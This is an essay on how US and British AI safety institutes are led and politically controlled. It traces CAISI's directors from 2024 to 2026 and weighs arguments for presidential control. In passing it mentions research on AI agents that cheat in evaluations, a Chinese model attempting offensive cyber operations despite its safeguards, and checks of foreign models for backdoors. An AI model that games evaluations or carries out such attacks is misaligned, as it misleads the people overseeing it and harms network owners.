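# Political control over the leadership of government AI safety institutes

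## What AI safety institutes are and who chooses their heads

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods or standards for doing so. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute. In early 2024 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

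CAISI is a small office with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* from November 2026. Even so, the White House and members of Congress have become involved in the question of who runs it, probably because the head has discretion over which models to test, which dangers to test them for, and how much of the results to publish. Statute gives little guidance on these decisions because Congress has not written CAISI's present duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026.

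### Testing, measuring and advising

The institutes mainly test AI models. Firms give an institute access to a new model before putting it on sale, and its staff test whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Anthropic and OpenAI also work with CAISI, whose scientists examine unreleased models.

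Institutes can test a model after release without such a bargain if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it run, because anyone can then download it. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese firm Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. In July, CAISI and the British institute examined Kimi K3, from another Chinese firm, Moonshot AI. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted their finding that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

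Testing AI models requires a good deal of research on how to test them. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own) told to book a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so it could pass despite a serious mistake along the way, and nobody would notice without going through every step. CAISI publishes research on related problems, such as agents that cheat in evaluations. It also writes guidance for firms, and NIST has announced one such set of practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

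An institute also advises the rest of its government, with varying influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities at issue, and his office seems to have run its own tests days before the model went offline. An article in Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people who could influence the president. The article also said that the British institute had more influence within its government.

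The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* makes CAISI responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, a duty that has little to do with measurement. NIST's current description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes it. The same small office is therefore meant to find faults in American models and to defend their makers' interests abroad, so two people could agree that a director is competent and still disagree about whether she is doing her job.

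### Why an institute is not a regulator

The Associated Press has compared AI safety institutes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. An AI safety institute tests models and sometimes publishes the results, but it does not prescribe safety standards. Most such institutes cannot license a model, fine its maker or forbid its sale. Shortly before he renamed the US institute CAISI, Lutnick said of it at an awards ceremony, "we're not going to regulate it", according to a Deadline report quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Commerce Department used other powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI firms has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The British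 institute also lacks direct regulatory powers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill dated 16 June, would establish CAISI in law. Firms would still enter testing agreements voluntarily, and the director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The bill would also bar any federal, state or local government from regulating an activity using information that a developer has handed over about it.

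Institutes therefore depend on firms' goodwill for access to models before release. A car maker has to meet the standards whoever runs the agency, but an AI firm that distrusts an institute's director can stop sending models. That gives AI firms an unusual stake in the appointment. Because access is voluntary, publication is nearly the only pressure an institute can apply by itself, and a government can stop it from publishing. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

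### How a head comes to office

Appointments to posts like these come in four kinds, and what separates them is mostly who can say no.

The NIST director goes through the most demanding procedure, because the president nominates the director and the Senate must confirm the choice. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, went through this process and took the oath as NIST's eighteenth director on 30 June 2026 (NIST, 2026). A Senate majority can block a nominee, and a single senator can cause long delays.

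The CAISI director sits one level below and is chosen by the Commerce Department without a Senate vote. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy aide at the White House, as the first director (Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Two months later Raimondo appointed five more people to the tier below the director, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

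Someone outside a department may in practice make a choice that formally belongs to it. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes a Commerce spokesman's statement that Fall "has been selected" when he became director in April 2026. The spokesman did not say who selected him. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in to remove Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, four days into Burns's tenure.

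In a career appointment on merit, the agency advertises a post, ranks the candidates on their qualifications, and expects the winner to stay when the government changes. Most of NIST's scientists hold jobs of this kind. The kinds of appointment can mix. Elham Tabassi, who became the institute's chief technology officer alongside Kelly, was a senior research scientist at NIST, but Raimondo named her to the new post.

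An acting head fills a vacant post temporarily without the full procedure. Raman has done this at CAISI since Fall resigned in July 2026, while also running NIST. For posts that require Senate confirmation, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits how long an acting head may serve, ordinarily to 210 days. In November 2026, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal civilian networks, was close to that limit. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* explained that a new nomination could pause the count. The limit does not apply to the CAISI post, which does not require Senate confirmation.

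The CAISI director's federal appointment category is less clear. A department can fill a senior job of this kind with a career executive, a noncareer executive (a political appointee whom it can dismiss at will), or someone on a limited term. Neither the 2024 announcement of Kelly nor the 2026 statement on Fall specifies the category. Burns's quick exit does not settle the question, because even a new career executive is normally on probation for a year and is fairly easy to dismiss during that time. The draft bill would also leave the category open. It would have the Secretary, acting through an under secretary, appoint a director with suitable experience, but it sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal.

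The Senate does not vote on the head of CAISI, and this matters in practice after the elections of November 2026. Democrats won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their Senate margin as at least 56 to 44. From January 2027 they can reject a nominee for NIST director, but they can influence who runs CAISI only through hearings, subpoenas, the budget or new law.

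### Four means of control

Political control means elected leaders using their powers over an agency to steer it. To control its leadership, they can choose or remove the head, leave the post empty, or move the work elsewhere.

Choosing the head is the least conspicuous form of political control, because a minister who picks someone with the same aims seldom has to give orders afterwards. When Lael Brainard, Biden's economic adviser, welcomed Kelly's appointment, she said openly that Kelly would "continue to advance the President's agenda on AI" at Commerce. Nobody needed to hide such a remark at the time, and it shows that a head can be both well qualified and politically close.

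Removal is more visible, but outsiders often cannot tell it from an ordinary departure. A Commerce official confirmed that the department had decided to go in a different direction on Burns, but the claim that hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, was behind the decision comes from press reports. Fall's case is less clear. The department confirmed that he resigned, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both men. The number of removals at CAISI in 2026 could therefore be one or two, depending on which account one believes.

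A government can also leave the director's post vacant. The staff then work under an acting head, who also runs another agency and whom the department can replace at any time. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a new CAISI director within weeks, but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

An empty post is weak evidence of intent, however. CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025, although Trump tried to fill the post. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*, he nominated Sean Plankey, but Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, reportedly blocked Plankey after the Department of Homeland Security ended a Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard. CyberScoop adds that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, also had a hold on Plankey, pending the release of a report on telecommunications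 security. Senate opposition cannot be the reason for the vacancy at CAISI, because the Senate does not vote on that post. The administration could fill it alone if it had a candidate it liked who was willing to serve, but it may not have had one.

The last means of control is to leave the head in place but move the head's responsibilities elsewhere. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report in The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both of whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official gave poor coordination with Commerce as the reason. Two former officials later told the Associated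 Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump had meanwhile put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported. Changes like these might leave a new CAISI director with little responsibility or authority.

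Moving the work would not necessarily weaken it. Some people who spoke about the White House arrangement thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Some members of Congress have considered placing CAISI in the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, because they doubt that safety testing belongs in a department devoted to economic growth.

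People disagree about whether governments should use these means at all. Some think the elected government should control the post because voters can hold a government, but not a technical expert, to account for what an institute does. Others want rules that protect the head from politicians, arguing that a head who can be fired over an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften it. A third view is that appointment rules matter less than either side supposes, and that a head's job is safe when the main parties agree on the institute's mandate, meaning what it is told to do and why.

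### Measuring leadership stability

All three views include claims about what keeps a head in office, and testing those claims requires a measure of leadership stability. Average tenure is badly misleading when a post is often vacant.

Average tenure does not measure how much of the time an institute has a director. Suppose two institutes, Alder and Birch, are compared over the same four years. Alder has two directors who serve 24 months each, one straight after the other. Birch has one director who serves 24 months, and the post is then empty for the other 24. Average tenure is 24 months at both, but Alder has a director for all 48 months and Birch for only half of them. If Birch found a second director during the empty period who left after one month, its average tenure would fall to 12.5 months, even though it would have had a director for 25 months instead of 24.

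Tenure figures can also hide a vacancy when they include acting heads. If Birch's records count an acting director's 24 months as an ordinary term, the average stays at 24 months and the vacancy does not appear in the figures. CISA is a real case of the same problem, because nearly two years without a confirmed director have not changed the average tenure of its confirmed directors.

Leadership stability therefore has to cover how long heads serve, how long the post is empty or has only an acting head, and whether departures follow political events such as an election, a change of minister or a public quarrel. The third measure needs the most careful interpretation, because political appointees usually leave when a new president takes office, whether or not anyone has a complaint about them. CAISI did poorly on the second measure in 2026. Fall resigned after about three months as director,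 and by early November CAISI had since gone longer than that without a permanent director.

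## Who has led the United States institute, 2024 to 2026

The US institute has had three directors since 2024, or two if the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns before he had really started. Whether he had is one of the points in dispute.

| Head | Start | End | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 | 5 February 2025 | About a year |
| Collin Burns | 20 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | Four days, or none |
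| Chris Fall | 23 April 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 88 days |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | 20 July 2026 | Still acting on 8 November 2026 | 111 days by then |

The dates given for Fall are when the press reported that the department had chosen him and when it reported his resignation. MeriTalk reports that he started about a week after the first date, which would make his tenure closer to 80 days.

### Kelly's year and the long gap after it

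The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 on Biden's instructions, according to The Daily Signal. Raimondo named Kelly about three months later. During Kelly's year, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release and began working with similar bodies abroad. She left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

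Her departure looks like part of an ordinary change of government, since she had come from Biden's White House. In the LinkedIn post announcing it, she wrote that the institute's "mission remains vital to the future of AI innovation", which doesn't read like a protest. She still had reason to worry about the institute, because Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and it was unclear what he planned to do with a body that no statute protected.

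Burns started 439 days after Kelly's last day. Early in that period, the institute's survival was in doubt, which may have made choosing a director seem less urgent. It narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, and had no part in an AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The administration was also proposing to cut NIST's budget.

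Press counts of departed leaders differ. MeriTalk called Fall the second director to resign within three months, while SAN's headline was *Third AI leader out in a year*. Kelly had left more than seventeen months before Fall, so SAN may have stretched the year to include her or counted someone who served between her and Burns. When Lutnick announced the institute's new name in June 2025, four months into the gap after Kelly left, his department's statement did not introduce a director.

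### What the renaming changed

Shortly before the announcement, Axios learned that the administration planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said the draft gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. The final name dropped "safety" and added "standards" and "innovation". The duties in the final statement are close to those the source described.

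The centre remained inside NIST, as it had been under Kelly, and its testing agreements and guidance remained voluntary. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A researcher who had joined in 2024 to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen could have continued that work in 2025.

The stated purpose of the work changed much more. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute never had the power to censor or regulate anyone, so he was probably attacking Biden's AI policy as a whole. His department also made the centre the industry's main federal contact for testing and told it to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

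Under the statement, the centre's tasks also cover assessing adversaries' AI systems, including any backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour, and tracking the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. Besides the two Chinese models already mentioned, the centre has published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These tasks matter to a director because reporting a Chinese model's weaknesses pleases almost everyone in Washington, whereas reporting an American model's weaknesses annoys a company that can withdraw its cooperation.

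The two parties described the institute's past very differently, but they agreed on much of what it should do next. Axios wrote that both Republicans and Democrats had viewed the institute as important under Biden. Kelly, a Democratic appointee, had defended its mission by pointing to its value to innovation, a word that Lutnick's department then put in the new name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, later called for making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST.

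The change of name in autumn 2026 seems to have had less to do with policy. Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST followed him in using the term. Its web page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017 and last changed on 30 September 2026, now describes "super intelligence efforts" consisting of research, testing, guidelines and standards. By 12 October the press was using CAISI's new name too.

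### Two accounts of Burns's exit

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where his LinkedIn profile listed him on the technical staff from December 2024. When the Commerce Department hired him, Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of the company's models, but Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and the two sides went to court.

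The Washington Post gave the more dramatic account of what followed, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post reported that Burns started on Monday 20 April and that the White House pushed him out on Thursday. Its sources, who spoke anonymously because they were describing private conversations, said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. A week later, Hansen, a technology reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk, summarised the same story, writing that Burns had been asked to resign after the White House realised where he used to work.

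The Daily Signal published a milder account that same Thursday. Its sources said that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but then selected Fall while Burns was still in the "onboarding process". The Commerce official who spoke of a different direction also thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The outlet corrected its story, which had at first said that Burns would leave CAISI. The correction fits the milder account, in which Burns had not yet started the job.

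The two accounts agree on more than they seem to. In both, the Commerce Department wanted Burns and then, within days, had Fall instead. They disagree about whether Burns had started, but that may only be a difference in wording, because many people spend their first week at a new employer on induction. The official's remark about a different direction is also compatible with White House pressure, because a department that gives way to the White House still has to choose someone else and can truthfully say that it did.

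Only the unnamed sources explain who made the decision and why. The speed of events gives their account some support, because Burns had no time to do anything that could have displeased his superiors. Whoever made the decision must have either objected to something that was already true of him or suddenly come to prefer Fall. If there was an objection, his employment at Anthropic is the obvious candidate.

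But his job at Anthropic was also easy to discover, which is a problem for the Post's account. The Commerce Department almost certainly knew where Burns worked when it picked him. If the White House learned of it only after he started, either nobody there had checked the appointment or those who had did not mind. Not everyone in the government shunned Anthropic, either. The Daily Signal noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was using the company's Mythos Preview model at the time, when only about 40 organisations had access to it. An official might also have disliked having a researcher test his former employer's products, whatever that official thought of the Pentagon quarrel, though the Commerce official did not mention this concern.

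Later articles tend to state the Post's version with more confidence than the Post's evidence supports. SAN stated as fact that the administration had pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the division had hired and then fired its director within days. Most of these articles don't independently confirm the story. MeriTalk credited the Post, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* attributed the story only to "reports at the time". The White House was probably involved in Burns's removal, but it is less certain that Anthropic was the whole reason.

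### Whether Fall was always temporary

The Commerce Department replaced a researcher from outside government with Fall, a scientific administrator from its own senior ranks. Fall had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and had also served as acting head of that department's agency for advanced research projects. He had held senior jobs at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office, and had then spent more than three years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. Just before he took over CAISI, he was senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

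He resigned on Monday 20 July, and a spokesman confirmed it the same day. A Commerce official claimed in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* that the appointment was always temporary, but Khanna cited press reports of an ousting.

The timing of the search for a new CAISI head supports the official's account. Raman took the oath as NIST director on 30 June, and by 20 July he had already been looking at candidates for several weeks. The search must therefore have begun about as soon as NIST had a director, as one would expect if Fall had agreed to fill in until then. Fall's previous job also supports the account, since a department that loses a director in four days will naturally look in-house for a temporary replacement.

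The April statement counts against the official's account. In it, a Commerce spokesman said Fall would be "the next Director" and praised the "scientific leadership" he would bring to evaluating frontier models, but did not mention a time limit. The word "temporary" appeared in public only after Fall had left, and it came from an anonymous source. Raman's early search is consistent with either explanation, because an administration that had decided in June to remove Fall would also have started looking for a successor before announcing anything.

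A temporary appointment also would not explain why Fall left when he did. No successor was ready, and Raman had held his job for less than three weeks. The administration was arguing about Chinese models and about how to oversee American ones. NDTV reported that the administration had not disclosed the reason for Fall's resignation. He does not seem to have hurried to another job, since the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, did not announce him as a vice president until 13 October (CSIS, 2026). He may have been waiting for that job to open, or he may just have been tired.

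The evidence about Fall is therefore thinner than the evidence about Burns. Reports on Burns give details of a particular week and a motive. The evidence about Fall consists of an official's claim about an intention three months old and, against it, a congressman's reference to press reports. If the official was right, the administration had gone from April to July without trying to keep a permanent director in the post. That would be strange for a centre that was examining some of the most powerful models in the world, though it would be a different failing from dismissing a permanent director.

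The department said that Raman would "continue to oversee" the centre and would also act as its director. Unlike Fall, he had been confirmed by the Senate, though for the NIST post, and that difference could matter to Congress. He was also reviewing candidates for the director's job. The department had promised a new director within weeks, but sixteen weeks had passed by the time of the Associated Press report in November.

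### Moving the work elsewhere

While the post changed hands, other parts of the government took up work close to CAISI's. An early sign was how the administration handled a new executive order on cybersecurity in June 2026. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, and the administration arranged for the company to meet with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to discuss how to comply. That month, while carrying out a new order that was probably the same one, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports.

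The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models involved still more people. The Commerce Department led the technical talks, but the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA also took part, according to sources in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One source thought Washington had involved far more agencies than a single technical problem needed. The original warning had reached the government when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing.

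Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was abroad at the G7 summit, and CAISI's researchers tested the protections on Anthropic's models. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic later said the researchers had found its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Because this is the company's account of CAISI's opinion, it is weaker evidence than a statement from CAISI would be. Still, it suggests that CAISI kept its technical role in June even though others made the decisions. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after two to three weeks.

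In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative that uses AI to help coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the named participants included the Commerce and Homeland Security departments but not CAISI. The omission may be less of a snub than it looks, even though finding out what AI models can do to computer networks is among the centre's main tasks. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and could take part under the department's name, and collecting reports of software flaws is a different job from testing models.

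The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on Sunday 4 October, is a larger change. Besides Clayton, its named members were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which had led the talks in June.

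Trump tasked the Force with coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead and with dealing with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies on the government's behalf. Its work with AI companies overlaps with CAISI's role as the industry's main point of contact. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter in need of "executive discretion and secrecy" (the AP's paraphrase). On that view, the Force changes who receives test results as well as who gives the orders.

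The Force's early discussions overlapped with CAISI's purpose. Kupor, its vice chair, said on 12 October that it was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims without relying on their own reports. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He spoke of independent auditors who would report to company boards, with officials able to check compliance and pursue enforcement. It is telling that the question was still open, since the government already had an office that tested models independently. But Kupor was also considering enforcement, and CAISI has no enforcement powers.

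How much authority the Force will gain is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out that it has none in statute. CAISI has none either, but the Force's members, unlike CAISI's, have direct access to the president. The White House has meanwhile asked the president's council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks of AI.

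On the day of Kupor's interview, The Information reported the plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross, their intended superiors, was among the four people Trump had named to the Force. If the plan went ahead, the lines of authority would be unclear to a new director. The centre's senior staff would answer to two White House officials while their acting director worked at NIST, and a task force led by the intelligence chief would coordinate policy over all of them.

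### Party or administration

Of the events in this record, the change of government in 2025 looks most like a dispute between the parties. A Democratic appointee left, and a Republican secretary renamed her institute and condemned the policy behind it. But he kept most of the institute's duties when he could have abolished it.

The trouble in 2026 was among people who worked for the same president. A Republican administration chose both Burns and Fall, and lost both within about three months. Democrats in Congress had no vote on either man. Khanna's letter and the August questions from members of Congress about why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports both came after the departures. Fall had served in the first Trump administration, so it is unlikely that he left over a lack of party loyalty.

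The reported objection to Burns was to his work at Anthropic rather than his politics, but people around Trump did not always separate the two. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios in June that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences", and the company had enlisted a security expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". These remarks came two months after Burns left and concerned a different dispute, so they don't show what anyone thought of him in April. But they suggest that some in the White House could have taken a job at Anthropic as a sign of a person's politics.

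The evidence of friction inside the administration is more direct. According to the Post, the White House reversed a Commerce Department choice. The two also gave different accounts of the later arrangements. CNA reports that a senior Commerce official described Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, while a White House official complained about poor coordination. The invitation dates from about April, the month in which Burns arrived and left. It is not known whether Lutnick made it willingly or under pressure after that episode.

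There were other quarrels in June, though none is known to have concerned the director's post. Sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and that Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together. Lutnick had once been out of favour, partly because he did not seem to have a firm grip on his department's responsibilities, but the export controls on Anthropic had restored his standing. The anonymous sources who described the quarrels may well have taken sides in them.

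Disorganisation alone could have produced much of the same record. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped Trump's AI policy, were leaving or had left by June, and a senior adviser to Cairncross was about to go. Axios described the AI team as taking shape "on the fly". In such a White House, an appointment can get through without close scrutiny and then be undone in its first week when somebody examines it. This would still be a failure inside one administration, but it would not require two factions that disagree about what CAISI is for.

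## The case for control by the elected government

If the White House did overrule the Commerce Department about Burns, it used a power that many lawyers and political scientists think a president should have. Their reasons are more about democracy than AI, and most of them wrote before AI safety institutes existed.

### The accountability argument

A full American version of the argument comes from Kagan (2001), in *Presidential Administration*. Elena Kagan had worked on domestic policy in Bill Clinton's White House, and she later became a Supreme Court justice. With the steps that its supporters usually take for granted filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

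1. The head of an agency makes choices that no law or measurement settles, such as how much risk the public should bear.
2. In a democracy, whoever makes such choices has to answer to the voters.
3. Voters do not elect agency heads. They elect a president, or a parliament from which a government comes.
4. Voters can fairly reward or punish a government only for what it controls.
5. The government must therefore be able to direct the head of an agency and, if directions fail, to replace her.

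Suppose an institute's director decides not to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the decision turns out badly. If the president could have overruled or replaced her, voters can blame him at the next election. But if a law prevented him from doing either, he can truthfully say he had no control over the decision, and voters have nobody to punish.

It is doubtful that elections discipline agencies, since hardly anyone votes on the basis of who runs a small testing office. Kagan conceded much of this, writing that winning a national election seldom proves public support for even the winner's main policies, let alone the details of regulation. She put more weight on presidents' incentives once in office. They need broad public support to get anything done, and that support depends on their overall record, so they have a reason to consider the whole country even in a second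 term.

Kagan also argued that if the president has less influence over an agency, then its permanent staff, interest groups and congressional committees have more, and all of them represent fewer people than he does. She cited Antonin Scalia, who as an appeals court judge had wondered whether independence from the president simply makes an agency more dependent on committees of Congress.

If the president did not control an AI institute's director, AI companies would probably gain the most influence, because the institute needs their models. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. That request was not improper, but a director who could ignore the president would still have to care what OpenAI thought. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee advanced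 models, NDTV reported. Voters would have even less control over such a body.

Kagan also thought that presidential control made government more effective. Large agencies tend to keep doing what they have always done, and a president can push them to act and can settle disputes between them. Only the White House could have directed all the agencies that took part in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models.

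### What presidents want and what the Constitution gives them

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in his 1985 chapter "The Politicized Presidency" that presidents of both parties try to control the whole government out of self-interest, because the public holds them responsible for its performance (summarised in Lewis, 2009, *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*). They move decisions into the White House and put their own appointees into the agencies. Moe doubted that career staff respond well to a president's direction. In his terms, career agencies offer "neutral competence" (professional skill without party loyalty), but presidents want "responsive competence" (skill in serving their own aims).

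Richard Nixon's presidency is one of the cases behind this theory. Nixon first let cabinet secretaries choose their own subordinates. When the departments did not respond as he wished, he built up a rival staff in the White House and, after the 1972 election, replaced appointees with loyalists. The reported reversal over Burns and the later plan to move CAISI officials to the White House look similar on a small scale.

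Moe was mainly explaining what presidents do. His theory justifies their behaviour only if one adds that a president who gets the blame should have the means to avoid it. Even then, a president may not need loyalists. Wolf (1999), in *Neutral and Responsive Competence*, re-examined the Bureau of the Budget, a professional agency that Moe thought presidents had found unresponsive. Wolf found that between 1939 and 1948 it served Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman well without losing its professionalism, and that both presidents chose to seek its advice. The bureau was by then part of the president's own executive office, so Wolf's findings are compatible with close presidential control and cast doubt only on the need to put a loyalist in charge. Lewis doubts that more political appointees give presidents more control, partly because presidents also use these jobs to reward supporters.

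The unitary executive theory rests on the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in the president. Its supporters infer that every executive official exercises the president's power, so the president must be able to control how they use it. Kagan quotes two supporters, Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash, who thought this control must include removing officials, cancelling their decisions and exercising their discretion himself. On this theory, Congress may not protect the head of an executive agency from dismissal, however good its practical reasons.

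Kagan accepted that Congress can protect agencies from the president. But she argued that when Congress gives a decision to an ordinary executive official without saying whether the president may direct that official, courts should presume that he may. Strauss, another scholar of administrative law, is among those who think the president is only an overseer unless a statute gives him the decision.

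Courts have faced these disagreements in removal cases, but they matter little for CAISI now, because no statute gives its director decisions that a president could usurp. They would matter if Congress gave the director a fixed term. Even then, a president who believed he had the constitutional power to dismiss any director could still think it wiser to keep a good one.

### Ministerial responsibility in Britain

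In Britain, the government answers to voters through Parliament. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* describes the principle that civil servants answer fully to ministers, and ministers answer fully to Parliament for everything that they and their departments do or fail to do. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability*, a minister has to explain what is happening and provide information, and may also have to put things right, apologise or, if something has gone seriously wrong, resign. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so a minister answers to Parliament for it.

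This arrangement would not work if civil servants could pursue their own policies. Yong (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, explains that their primary duty is therefore to support the government in office. He thinks the doctrine is appealing because it seems to fit the civil service into common-sense ideas about democracy. But he asks whether the civil service should have a different role when democratic institutions are weakening and populist politicians treat it as an obstacle between themselves and the people.

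British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition on merit, and ministers control them mainly by telling them what to do. The doctrine of ministerial responsibility does not require ministers to choose agency heads for their politics. Someone can therefore accept the doctrine in full and still want a new government to keep the director of an AI institute, provided the director carries out the new government's policy.

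In practice, ministers are also held responsible for things they do not control. Green, writing in *Prospect* magazine, calls a minister's position "responsibility without power", because a minister can do little if officials give him false information. A supporter of political control might answer that ministers need more power over the officials they rely on, but a minister who can dismiss the head of an agency can also pass on blame that, under the doctrine of individual ministerial responsibility, belongs to him. In 1995 the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed Derek Lewis, the head of the Prison Service, after criticism of an escape from Parkhurst jail, and stayed in office himself. The Politics Teacher's *Individual Ministerial Responsibility* uses the case to illustrate doubt about who is accountable when a minister makes policy and an agency head runs operations.

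### Why AI may strengthen the argument

Supporters of political control can argue that although much of an AI institute's work is measurement, measurements settle few of the questions a government faces. Suppose testers find that a model gives useful help in 3 of 100 attempts to break into a power company's network. Whether the developer should delay the release also depends on what would be lost by waiting, whether a Chinese competitor is about to publish something similar, and how much risk Americans ought to accept for speed. Kagan wrote that agency experts have "neither democratic warrant nor special competence" to make value judgements of this kind.

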